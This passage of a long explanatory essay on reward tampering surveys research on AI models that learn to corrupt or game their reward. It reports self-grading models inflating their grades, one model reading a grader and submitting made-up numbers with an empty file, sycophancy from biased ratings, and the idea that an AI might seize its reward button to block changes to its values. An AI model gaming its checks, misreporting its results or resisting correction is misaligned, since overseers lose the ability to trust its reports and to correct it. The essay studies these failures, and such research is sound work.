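| Equal chances (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 but earned almost nothing, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agents observed similar rewards, but with two or four goal tiles they earned at least half of the available 0.9 on average. In individual runs, an agent earned about 0.9 per step if it picked a goal tile and nothing if it picked the corrupt tile, so the owner of a single robot would get one of these results rather than the average.

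With one goal tile, the agent should earn about 0.45 at any of the three thresholds, because all three lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and so admit the same two tiles. At a threshold of 0.8 it earned 0.05, which is too low to be chance over 100 runs. The program probably didn't choose between the tiles as evenly as the definition requires. The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem assumes plenty of good states and at least 20 of the 25 tiles were nearly worthless.

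Few real tasks let an agent earn a high reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues define a more general version of quantilisation that chooses among policies that draw rewards from different states, but they say it needs too much data and computation for practical use. They expect quantilisation to work well in the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. The agent could give up that 20 per cent and choose from a large range of winning policies. Quantilisation might also make wireheading less likely if few policies lead to it, but the agent might have to give up a large part of its observed reward.

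### Mistakes and sabotage

Everitt and Hutter don't analyse how other people might wirehead their agent. Someone could alter the reward after the judge has sent it, for example by tampering with the cable, and this would give the agent an ordinary delusion.

The judge can also send the wrong reward. For example, a tired chess judge might mix up the players and award −1 for a win. This is not a delusion in the 2016 model, because the sensor passes the −1 on unchanged and the inner and observed rewards are equal. The assumption that delusion must be deliberate is therefore satisfied, but the value learner still learns that winning is bad. In the 2017 model, the same reward is corrupt because the true reward for a win is 1.

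A saboteur could award the same −1 on purpose. Researchers call this poisoned feedback to distinguish it from honest mislabelling, but the agent receives the same number in both cases and cannot tell them apart. A designer could protect the agent by asking several judges. If at most three are careless or hostile and the others are always right, seven judges are enough, by the same reasoning as for rooms. This protection fails if a saboteur can pose as ten judges, or if honest judges share a bias that makes the majority wrong.

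Shared bias probably contributed to a problem with GPT‑4o, a language model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes to the training may have combined to cause this. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, but it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

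In this account, nobody sabotaged the ratings and the model didn't tamper with them. More ratings of the same kind would not have helped. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But this test relied on much the same judgement as the ratings, so it was unlikely to expose the ratings' bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

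*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another faulty reward, which led OpenAI's models to keep mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained the models to adopt ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality by rewarding playful language, but the reward unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI's researchers examined, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. The models had not interfered with the reward, which was faulty from the start.

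The fault also affected answers that the reward had never applied to. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions became more common under that personality during training, however, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. In the grid experiment, a corrupt tile misleads the agent only about that tile. A language model applies what it learns in one situation to others, so even a few corrupt situations may do a lot of damage. Everitt and colleagues listed this kind of generalisation among their open questions.

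OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT‑5.5 before it found the cause. That model mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the mentions.

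## How trial and error turns an accident into a habit

The reward that favoured goblins was faulty regardless of what OpenAI's models did. Other faults appear only after a particular action, like the short-circuit that the house robot causes by stepping into the shower. An agent that knows nothing about such a fault can still learn to trigger it regularly, because training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high reward.

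### One bump against a shelf

Suppose a robot is learning to load a dishwasher. A sensor on a shelf sends a reward of 1 if all the plates are in the rack at the end of an attempt, and 0 otherwise. If the robot's elbow knocks the shelf, the sensor jams and reports 1 until the next attempt starts. The robot acts without planning ahead, using a policy that gives each possible movement a probability. A training program adjusts these probabilities.

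At first the robot explores by moving more or less at random. It never gets all the plates in, but in one attempt it swings its arm too far, hits the shelf with its elbow and receives a reward of 1. The training program then identifies which movements to credit with the reward, a step researchers call credit assignment, and makes those movements more likely. The elbow hits the shelf more often, each hit brings another 1, and the program strengthens the swing further.

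We can follow the numbers in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. As Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, describe it, the method samples several responses to the same prompt and updates the model according to their relative rewards. In the usual version, the program computes an advantage A for each attempt from its reward r:

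A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of eight attempts hits the shelf and the other seven get 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The attempt that hit the shelf has an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the others has about −0.38. As the habit spreads, the advantages change:

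| Attempts out of eight that hit the shelf | Advantage of each attempt that hits it | Advantage of each attempt that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

By the time seven attempts in eight hit the shelf, the program discourages the remaining attempt as strongly as it encouraged the first bump.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. If the robot opens the dishwasher door in the same way in all eight attempts, the upward push from the lucky attempt cancels the downward pushes from the others, and the door-opening stays as likely as before. The program strengthens only what set the lucky attempt apart, which includes the wide swing of the arm. It may also include some irrelevant movement, but later groups will tend to correct this. Training can therefore pick out the cause of the false reward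 even though neither the program nor the robot has any representation of the sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* allows for this. It grants that tampering may require advanced causal reasoning but adds, citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that competence often precedes comprehension.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, it also doesn't matter how far the false reward exceeds the real one. Suppose the robot has become good at its job and earns a real reward of 1 in seven attempts, but in the eighth it jams a sensor that then reports 10. The advantages are again 2.65 and −0.38, and they would be the same if the sensor reported a billion. The program now discourages the seven attempts in which the robot loaded the dishwasher properly. If the sensor jams at 1, however, all eight rewards are equal and the program doesn't reinforce the jamming.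 A false reward that is no higher than the real one therefore mainly affects learners that still fail at their task.

A sensor that jams at 0 has the opposite effect. If the other seven attempts each earn 1, the bump gets an advantage of −2.65 and the robot learns to avoid it. Everitt and Hutter's value learner may have no reason to avoid a constant 0, but experience gives this robot a reason if its other attempts earn some reward.

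### How likely the first accident is

The robot can learn the habit only if it first bumps the shelf by accident. If it does so once in a thousand attempts on average, it is almost certain (99.97 per cent) to bump the shelf at least once in a thousand groups of eight attempts. If the chance is one in a million, it will probably never bump the shelf in that time, and will learn to load plates or learn nothing. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this kind, in which the solution a model ends up with can depend on the strategies it happens to try first.

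Long exploits are much harder to find by accident. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code with a particular sequence of actions. If such a sequence took twenty presses, with ten buttons to choose from each time, random play would find it about once in 10<sup>20</sup> tries. An agent would need to plan it or receive extra reward for each part of the sequence. This supports Everitt and Hutter's view that tampering takes deliberate action, but only for exploits that are long and give no reward until the end.

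An agent can learn an exploit without such luck if the reward rises gradually as the agent gets closer to it. The same paper repeats Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". If this is true, the algorithm would not need a concept of emotion. It would be enough that posts that put people in a certain mood tended to be followed by more likes, and that training made such posts more frequent.

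### Rewards that no action can affect

Now suppose the sensor stays jammed after the first bump. Every later attempt gets a reward of 1, whether the elbow hits the shelf, the plates go into the rack or the robot stands still. All the advantages are therefore 0, and the policy stops changing. The robot will never learn to load the dishwasher, but it won't learn to hit the shelf either. It can learn to seek a constant reward only if some actions lead to that reward and others don't.

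Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, confirmed part of this while training language models on mathematics problems. They gave each answer a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, regardless of its content, and 0 otherwise. When they set the probability to zero, every answer got 0 and the model did not change, as they had expected from the mathematics.

Their main result was more surprising: when answers received a reward of 1 at random, with probability one half, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 percentage points on a standard set of 500 problems. Rewarding correct answers improved it by 29.1 points. Nothing the model wrote could make a random reward more likely, so there was no exploit to find, but training still changed its behaviour a great deal.

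In any one group, the coin falls unevenly, and the program strengthens the lucky answers as if they had earned their reward. We would expect these pushes to cancel out over many groups. Shao and colleagues at first left open why they didn't, but in their revision of February 2026 they point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model. Suppose, as a simplified case, that an update stops raising a probability once it has grown by a fifth. Behaviour that the model shows 10 per cent of the time can then rise only to 12 per cent, while behaviour that it shows 90 per cent of the time would pass 100 per cent before reaching the limit, so the limit never applies. Random rewards would therefore favour what the model already does most. Qwen mostly reasoned by writing out computer code without running it, and the share of answers that did so rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. Before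 training, such answers had been right 60.9 per cent of the time, against 28.0 per cent for the rest, but the same process could presumably strengthen a bad habit too.

Most models from other families gained little or nothing from such rewards, and some got worse. Critics suspect that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random ones made training unstable, and inverted ones made performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that training on incorrect answers greatly improved Qwen3-8B but not a Llama or an OLMo model, and attributed the gains to memorised answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. On questions from a 2025 mathematics competition, which were too new for any of the models to have seen,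 rewards other than correctness changed Qwen's score by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Memorisation probably doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes a model's output more uniform, but find that this alone doesn't improve the model. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, and they expect benefits even without memorised problems. Mao and colleagues did find gains on synthetic problems. They trained two versions of one OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When both learned from the earlier version's answers, the earlier version improved by an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs and the later one by 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5 to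 80 per cent, so its other 15 runs gained less than half a point on average. Because the rewards were random, chance played a large part in which runs improved, but only the later version was able to benefit so much.

None of these explanations requires the model to seek the random reward. Seeking it could not have earned more reward than other habits, so training would not have favored it.

### Whether a trained agent wants reward

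The dishwasher robot's habit of hitting the shelf doesn't show that it wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce agents that want reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. In these methods, reward changes the agent's future behaviour. Turner proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests something pleasant that the agent must be pursuing.

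In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is presumably processing information about rubbish at the time, so each press strengthens routines for recognising and grabbing rubbish. Later, the robot works out that the button causes these changes. Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because training has never strengthened any thought about obtaining button presses. Similarly, if the training room had blue walls, every success would have occurred near a blue wall, but we would not expect the robot to look for blue walls.

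A common objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't make this their main aim. Training also selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If the robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching goals and reaching red things.

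Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised planner on which *AIXIjs* is based, would wirehead, but thinks this has no practical relevance to trained systems. He therefore disagrees with Cohen and colleagues, who predict that advanced agents will take control of how their reward is provided. He reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, cited their paper in a talk where he described trained systems as reward maximisers by default.

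Turner agrees that if an AI presses the button while exploring early in training, credit assignment will make it more likely to press it again. He proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it will do, much as parents would keep cocaine away from a baby. His argument therefore covers agents whose rewards were sound during training. Everitt and Hutter rely on the same condition when they assume that no delusion occurs by accident. Designers can meet this condition when the risk is a button they can lock up, but not when it is a fault they don't know about.

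Turner also argues that a real agent would not explore enough to discover wireheading. Some learning methods provably converge on the best policy, but the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. This is a good reason to doubt that a robot will find a distant or elaborate exploit, but it doesn't apply to one as easy to reach as a shelf next to the dishwasher. The Q-learning programs in Everitt and colleagues' grid experiment also had no foresight, yet they settled on the corrupt tile. Q-learning is not a policy-gradient method, but a policy-gradient learner could get its first false reward in the same way.

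Even then, the agent may not carry the habit into new situations. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how models learn to cheat. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce cheating by reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. When they trained models directly on examples, the GPT-OSS family generalised much more readily than Qwen 3. Most such exploits are reward hacking rather than wireheading, but it is similarly uncertain whether a robot that has learned to hit one shelf would keep the habit in another kitchen.

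### Models that already know about reward

The other main reply to Turner concerns agents that understand how people train them. A language model has usually read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about its reward from the start. Turner acknowledges that he had not yet analysed this case, but he describes how such thoughts could take hold. If someone eats a pizza while thinking how rewarding it will be, that thought is strengthened along with the eating, and they become slightly more likely to act for the sake of reward next time. A model that reasons about what will score well, and then solves the problem honestly, could likewise acquire an intention to get reward without ever having corrupted anything.

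*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical toy model to examine when this would happen. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model practises a hundred different tasks, ten times each. A habit that helps with only one task can be reinforced at most ten times, while the general habit of working out what will earn reward can be reinforced up to a thousand times. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough. Turner also noted that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward across many tasks, though he added that it selects equally hard for doing the tasks. The general habit's advantage also depends on how well practice in one task carries over to others, and EleutherAI's experience with Qwen 3 suggests that it doesn't always carry over.

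Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, agrees that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes an agent care about reward. But he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice, and is unsure how strategic they will become.

Knowing about reward could also lead an agent to leave the button alone. Turner expects an intelligent robot that cares about putting rubbish away to decide against pressing the button, because it would foresee that pressing would train it to care about the button, and more rubbish would then be left lying about. He thinks most people avoid wireheading for this reason. Steven Byrnes made part of the case earlier in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, remarking that even experts sometimes talk loosely as if such agents planned to maximise future reward. An agent can refuse reward for the sake of something else only if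 maximising reward is not its goal.

This protection works only if the robot cares about rubbish and understands what the button would do to it before it first presses the button. If it presses the button by accident while it is still clumsy, training will already have changed what it does by the time it can foresee the effects. Foresight may also give it a different reason to interfere. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that an AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it doesn't endorse. It would then be tampering with the signal on purpose, but not to get reward.

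### What remains of the 2016 claim

Everitt and Hutter say that self-delusion usually requires deliberate action by the agent. The dishwasher robot did have to act, because its sensor would have kept working if it had not hit the shelf, but it did not have to intend the result. It first hit the shelf by accident, and it can learn to repeat the bump through trial and error without understanding any more than it did the first time.

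The hundredth bump is deliberate if the robot has learned to predict the sensor's reading and chooses its movements accordingly. If it has only a habit, it hits the shelf because doing so jammed the sensor in the past, without predicting the result. If an observer guaranteed a reward of 1 for every attempt, a robot that plans would no longer need the shelf, but one with only a habit would keep hitting it and never unlearn this, because equal rewards make every advantage 0.

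Everitt and Hutter's argument that tampering uses up time is also much weaker here. The first bump took no time from anything the robot had planned to do, and afterwards the false reward more than made up for the time spent. Removing the agent's incentive to tamper, as they propose, would not have prevented the habit, because the training program strengthens rewarded movements whether or not the agent has a motive for them. Their value learner chooses actions by calculating expected utility, so it would not form a habit this way. But designers who used reward to train a neural network to behave like a value learner would expose the network to the same accidents.

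Repairing the sensor may not end the habit. Suppose somebody screws the sensor to the wall, so that hitting the shelf no longer brings a reward. If the robot still loads the dishwasher properly now and then, those attempts will earn a 1, and the habit will weaken. If it now hits the shelf every time and never finishes loading the plates, every attempt in the group gets 0. All the advantages are then 0, so the robot keeps hitting the shelf.

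## Agents that mistake their own actions for evidence

The dishwasher robot's jammed sensor reported rewards that the robot had not earned. An agent can also form a false belief by treating its own choice as evidence about the world, even when every sensor works, nobody interferes and all its rewards are correct.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse this error in sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. They call the error self-delusion, the term that two of them, Everitt and Hutter, had used in their 2016 paper for altered rewards.

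A sequence model trained on records of an expert at work can predict what she will do next. If the model replaces her and does whatever it predicts she would do, it can go wrong when she bases her choices on something the records leave out.

### A prize, a frog and two boxes

In Ortega and colleagues' example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained only on which box she opens and what she finds will learn that she opens each box half the time and always gets the prize.

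If she opens box 1, the model can work out where the prize is:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1.

Now the model takes her place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It adds this choice to the record and applies the same formula, which gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. The formula would have given box 2 the same probability if the model had picked that one, and half the time the box it picks will contain the frog.

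The formula is wrong here because the model would have had the same chance of picking box 1 wherever the prize was. The correct calculation is

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2.

The first calculation conditions on the choice. It treats the choice as having come about in the usual way, and therefore as evidence about its causes. The second treats the choice as an intervention, which cuts it off from its usual causes, so we can use it only to predict its effects. Suppose a man sees his neighbour, who always checks the forecast, leave with an umbrella. He can infer that it will probably rain. If he picks up an umbrella himself without checking the forecast, he learns nothing about the weather, though he can still predict that he will stay dry. Ortega and colleagues mention a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to the sensory system, and researchers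 suspect that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

The second calculation requires information about what causes what, which the records alone don't provide. If someone instead put the prize into whichever box the player had chosen, the records would look exactly the same, but choosing box 1 really would mean that the prize was there. If the model were shown where the prize was before choosing, the two calculations would agree.

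### When losing makes the agent more confident

In the box game, opening a box reveals the truth at once, but feedback does not always correct the model's error so quickly. In a second example, a player repeatedly chooses among the five arms of a slot machine. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

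A model that conditions on its own pulls draws two conclusions from each. It takes the pull itself as six times more likely if that arm is the best one, since 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The result then multiplies the odds by 3 if the arm pays out and by 1/3 if it doesn't. These figures follow from the example and show how much one pull changes the odds that the chosen arm is better than any given other arm:

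| Result of the pull | Model that conditions on its choice | Model that treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays out | Odds × 18 | Odds × 3 |
| The arm pays nothing | Odds × 2 | Odds × 1/3 |

The conditioning model therefore assigns a higher probability to an arm being the best after pulling it, even when the pull loses. After ten losing pulls of the same arm, that probability would be more than 99 per cent.

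Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of model. In two of the conditioning runs, the model settled on a wrong arm, and in one of these it pulled that arm 19 times and won only 5 of the 20 rounds. In all three intervening runs, the model tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Three runs are too few to show how often the error occurs. The program may also have used a more consistent expert than the paper describes, because even a model certain of which arm is best should pull it only about 60 per cent of the time.

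### Language models that read their own text

A language model can make this error because each word it writes becomes part of its input, and it learned from text by people who knew things the text doesn't mention. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the claim with more confidence. If the prompt included the paper's title page, the guess would hardly matter. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the error to be negligible when the observations give enough information about the hidden facts.

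*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same account to models that describe pictures. Such a model's estimate of what is in the picture affects both its earlier words and its next ones. The model therefore overestimates how much the earlier words themselves support the next ones, and it may mention objects that aren't there.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in recent models. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous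 total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy was not due to wrong totals carrying over.

Larger models showed the effect too. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect after a correct history but got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of the most likely continuation, or that earlier turns may have influenced them less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports the effect in more realistic agent tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon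 Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models could keep a simple written counter under conditions where they failed to keep a running total.

This error differs slightly from the one in the box game, because the model could see the word list and its last total and didn't need to guess any hidden fact. It may have taken the mistakes as a sign that whoever wrote the answers was careless, and continued in the same manner. Douglas and colleagues describe a similar confusion about who is acting. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among random players, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win. A model that has learned from these players and is asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds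 of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose diamonds in the other two rounds as well and be sure to win.

A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them apart from other text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models can do this after the additional training that turns them into assistants. Their uncertainty about the next word, measured as entropy, was three to four times lower when they read their own text than when they read other text. A model without this training showed almost no difference. When asked, Llama-3.1-70B could also often tell that someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

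A model can recognise its own text and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. A model that took its guess about Maxwell as evidence would also become less uncertain after reading it. G. and Lindsey acknowledge that their models were well behind the leading ones and that they did not test agents, whose input mixes their own words with search results and files. Some recent models do worse after reading their own mistakes, but we don't know how much of this comes from the error that Ortega and colleagues describe.

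### What the remedies need

If designers know the causal structure, they can program the agent to learn from the results of its choices but not from the choices themselves. The intervening strategy in the slot-machine example works this way. The agent guesses which arm is best, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and acts as the expert would if the guess were right.

For models that have to learn from examples, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. During training, the model makes its own choice, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then says what she would have done. Suppose the model opens box 2 and the expert says "box 1". The training program adjusts the model towards the expert's answer, but the game continues from the model's choice. The model's random choices don't help predict what the expert will say, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. But the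 expert has to be available throughout training.

Recordings of the expert can't replace her. If the model picks box 2 in a round where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Any recording in which she picked box 2 comes from a different round, one where the prize was in box 2. More recordings would have the same gap. Ortega and colleagues call learning from recordings alone an open problem, and it remains difficult. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) considers a setting where exact imitation is impossible and aims for the closest possible match to the expert. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) still starts from the difference between what an expert's records show and what happens when the imitator acts.

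Douglas and colleagues found a remedy that needs no expert after the initial training. They first trained a small model on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game, while the other five had positions that changed from game to game and that only the experts knew. The model learned that the padlock opens once a player has flipped the switches, and it predicted the same for its own guesses. The researchers then let it play, labelled its failures, and trained it on these games. Their measure of delusion, which compares the model's predictions of success with its actual success rate, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

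The share of padlocks the model opened hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The model still couldn't predict the five changing positions, but it no longer treated its guesses as correct.

Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that learns from its own text will only confirm its delusions. The padlock model avoided this when it learned from its own games because the records included its failures. If the guess about Maxwell goes back into the training data uncorrected, it will look like any other statement by someone who knew the author. Douglas and colleagues think that training on human feedback, which also lets a model learn from its own outputs, may reduce the error in language models, but they did not test this.

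### Self-delusion or a wrong inference

This error depends on the agent's own action, since a model that only watches the expert makes correct predictions. But the agent does not act to mislead itself, and it gains no reward from the error. The slot-machine player that stuck to a wrong arm won 5 times in 20 rounds, while the best arm would have paid out about 15 times. Removing an incentive to tamper therefore wouldn't prevent the error.

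An agent that mistakes its own actions for evidence is arguably suffering from accidental self-delusion. The philosophical article *Scrutinizing the foundations* (2024) distinguishes such delusions from merely unfaithful output. During training, the record of choices carried information about the hidden fact because an informed expert made them. When the model acts, it replaces her choices with its own, and the record no longer carries that information. This resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, where the output of the agent's own program replaces an observation. The effect can also last as long as that of a stuck sensor.

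The agent receives a correct report of every win and loss from the slot machine, so the delusion function is the identity and Everitt and Hutter's assumption about deliberate delusion holds throughout. An agent with the same inputs would have no false beliefs if it used the right calculation, whereas no calculation could recover what the judge awarded from a sensor stuck at 1. The agent's mistake is therefore an ordinary inference error under the 2016 definition. Everitt and Hutter's value learner would not make this error, because it changes its beliefs about the judge only in response to states and rewards.

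If we still count this mistake as self-delusion, it is a much more serious counterexample to their claim than the robot in the shower, because it doesn't require a rare accident. An imitator that lacks the expert's information can make the mistake every time it acts.

The error can also mislead an agent that plans. Ortega and colleagues warn that it affects models that choose actions by calculating which are likely given that a goal is reached. For example, suppose half of a doctor's patients are ill. She looks at each patient's test result, sends the healthy ones home and treats the others, of whom 80 per cent recover. A model that never sees the test results learns that everyone she sends home is well a week later. If it chose the action with the best predicted result, it would send all its patients home, even the ill ones. It would do so because being sent home seems to be evidence that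 a patient is healthy, much as the chess agent loses on purpose to make its evidence more favourable. But the model would not have tampered with anything, and a week later it would receive an accurate report that half of its patients were still ill.

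## What language models do to their own reward signals

An agent that mistakes its own actions for evidence draws a false conclusion from an accurate signal. Language models can also corrupt the signal itself, because they write the text and code that a grader checks, and in some experiments the grade too. People have usually made this possible, by mistake or on purpose. It is harder to tell whether a model chose to corrupt the signal for the effect on its grade or had only learned a habit that has this effect.

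### Models that grade their own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines the simplest case, a model that marks its own work and receives the mark as its reward. The paper first gives a condition under which manipulating the reward is always the best policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the agent can take a manipulating action with an expected reward of 1, while honest work on the task brings at most r<sub>task</sub>, which is less than 1. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of each reward relative to the one before. An agent that always manipulates then gets

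1 + γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/(1 − γ).

An agent that works on the task for one step and manipulates its reward from then on gets at most r<sub>task</sub> + γ/(1 − γ). This is at least 1 − r<sub>task</sub> less than it would get by manipulating from the start, so even one step of work on the task lowers its return.

For example, suppose honest work brings a reward of at most 0.8 per step, manipulation brings 1, and γ is 0.9. Manipulating at every step is worth 10, while working honestly for one step and then manipulating is worth at most 9.8. The honest step loses at least 0.2 whatever γ is, so a short-sighted agent would manipulate its reward too. But the condition is demanding, because manipulation has to be available in every state and always bring the full reward. A model that grades itself meets it, since it only has to write down a 1, but the chess agent did not, because tampering with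 its sensor risked forfeiting the game.

The researchers then trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward? | Average grade minus average accuracy on summaries |
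|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside check | – |
| Honest | Yes | An outside check | 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | 0.92 |

Llama soon received a reward of about 0.95 per summary when its own grades set the reward, although its accuracy was only about 0.05. In the Control condition, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grades for film reviews exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still had an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to manipulate its reward without abandoning the task. The researchers suggest that manipulation becomes dominant earlier on ambiguous tasks because honest work has a lower expected reward on those tasks.

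The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so the difference between them, about 0.37 on summaries, comes from control over the reward. The other 0.55 appears even when the grade has no effect on the reward. Some of it may not be overconfidence. The researchers measured a summary's accuracy by its ROUGE score, which compares its wording with that of a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. In the Honest condition, the model also received the outside score whatever grade it wrote, so training did not reward honest grading or systematically correct grades that were too high.

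The inflated grades do not show that the models meant to inflate them. The prompts were the same whether or not a model's grade set its reward, so a model couldn't have learned from them which case it was in. Training could have strengthened the habit without the model planning anything, as it did with the dishwasher robot. The robot needed a lucky accident first, whereas a model gets more reward as soon as it happens to write a slightly higher grade than usual. Once nearly every grade is 1, the rewards hardly differ, so training stops changing the summaries, even if they are poor.

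To look for intention, the researchers would have had to test the models after training. For example, they could have told a Selfgrade model that its grade no longer counted and checked whether the grades fell. Without such a test, the best description is that the researchers gave the models control of the reward and the models learned to use it during training.

The paper warns that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades do not affect its reward. Such inflation would be deliberate, but the experiment does not test for it.

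### Shortcuts past a grader

A separate program usually grades coding and research tasks, and a model can score well by exploiting that program's weaknesses. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, dating from 2024 and 2025, did this. The models worked in a closed computing environment on tasks such as tracing a fault through log files or making a program run faster. Their instructions did not mention cheating. A grader outside the environment recalculated the results, and a log recorded each model's actions.

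On the standard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit. OpenAI's o3 used one 11.8 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9 per cent. In one case, R1-Zero was supposed to train a small predictive model and report how well it worked. It read the program that checked submissions and found that it required only a few numbers and a file. R1-Zero then made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file.

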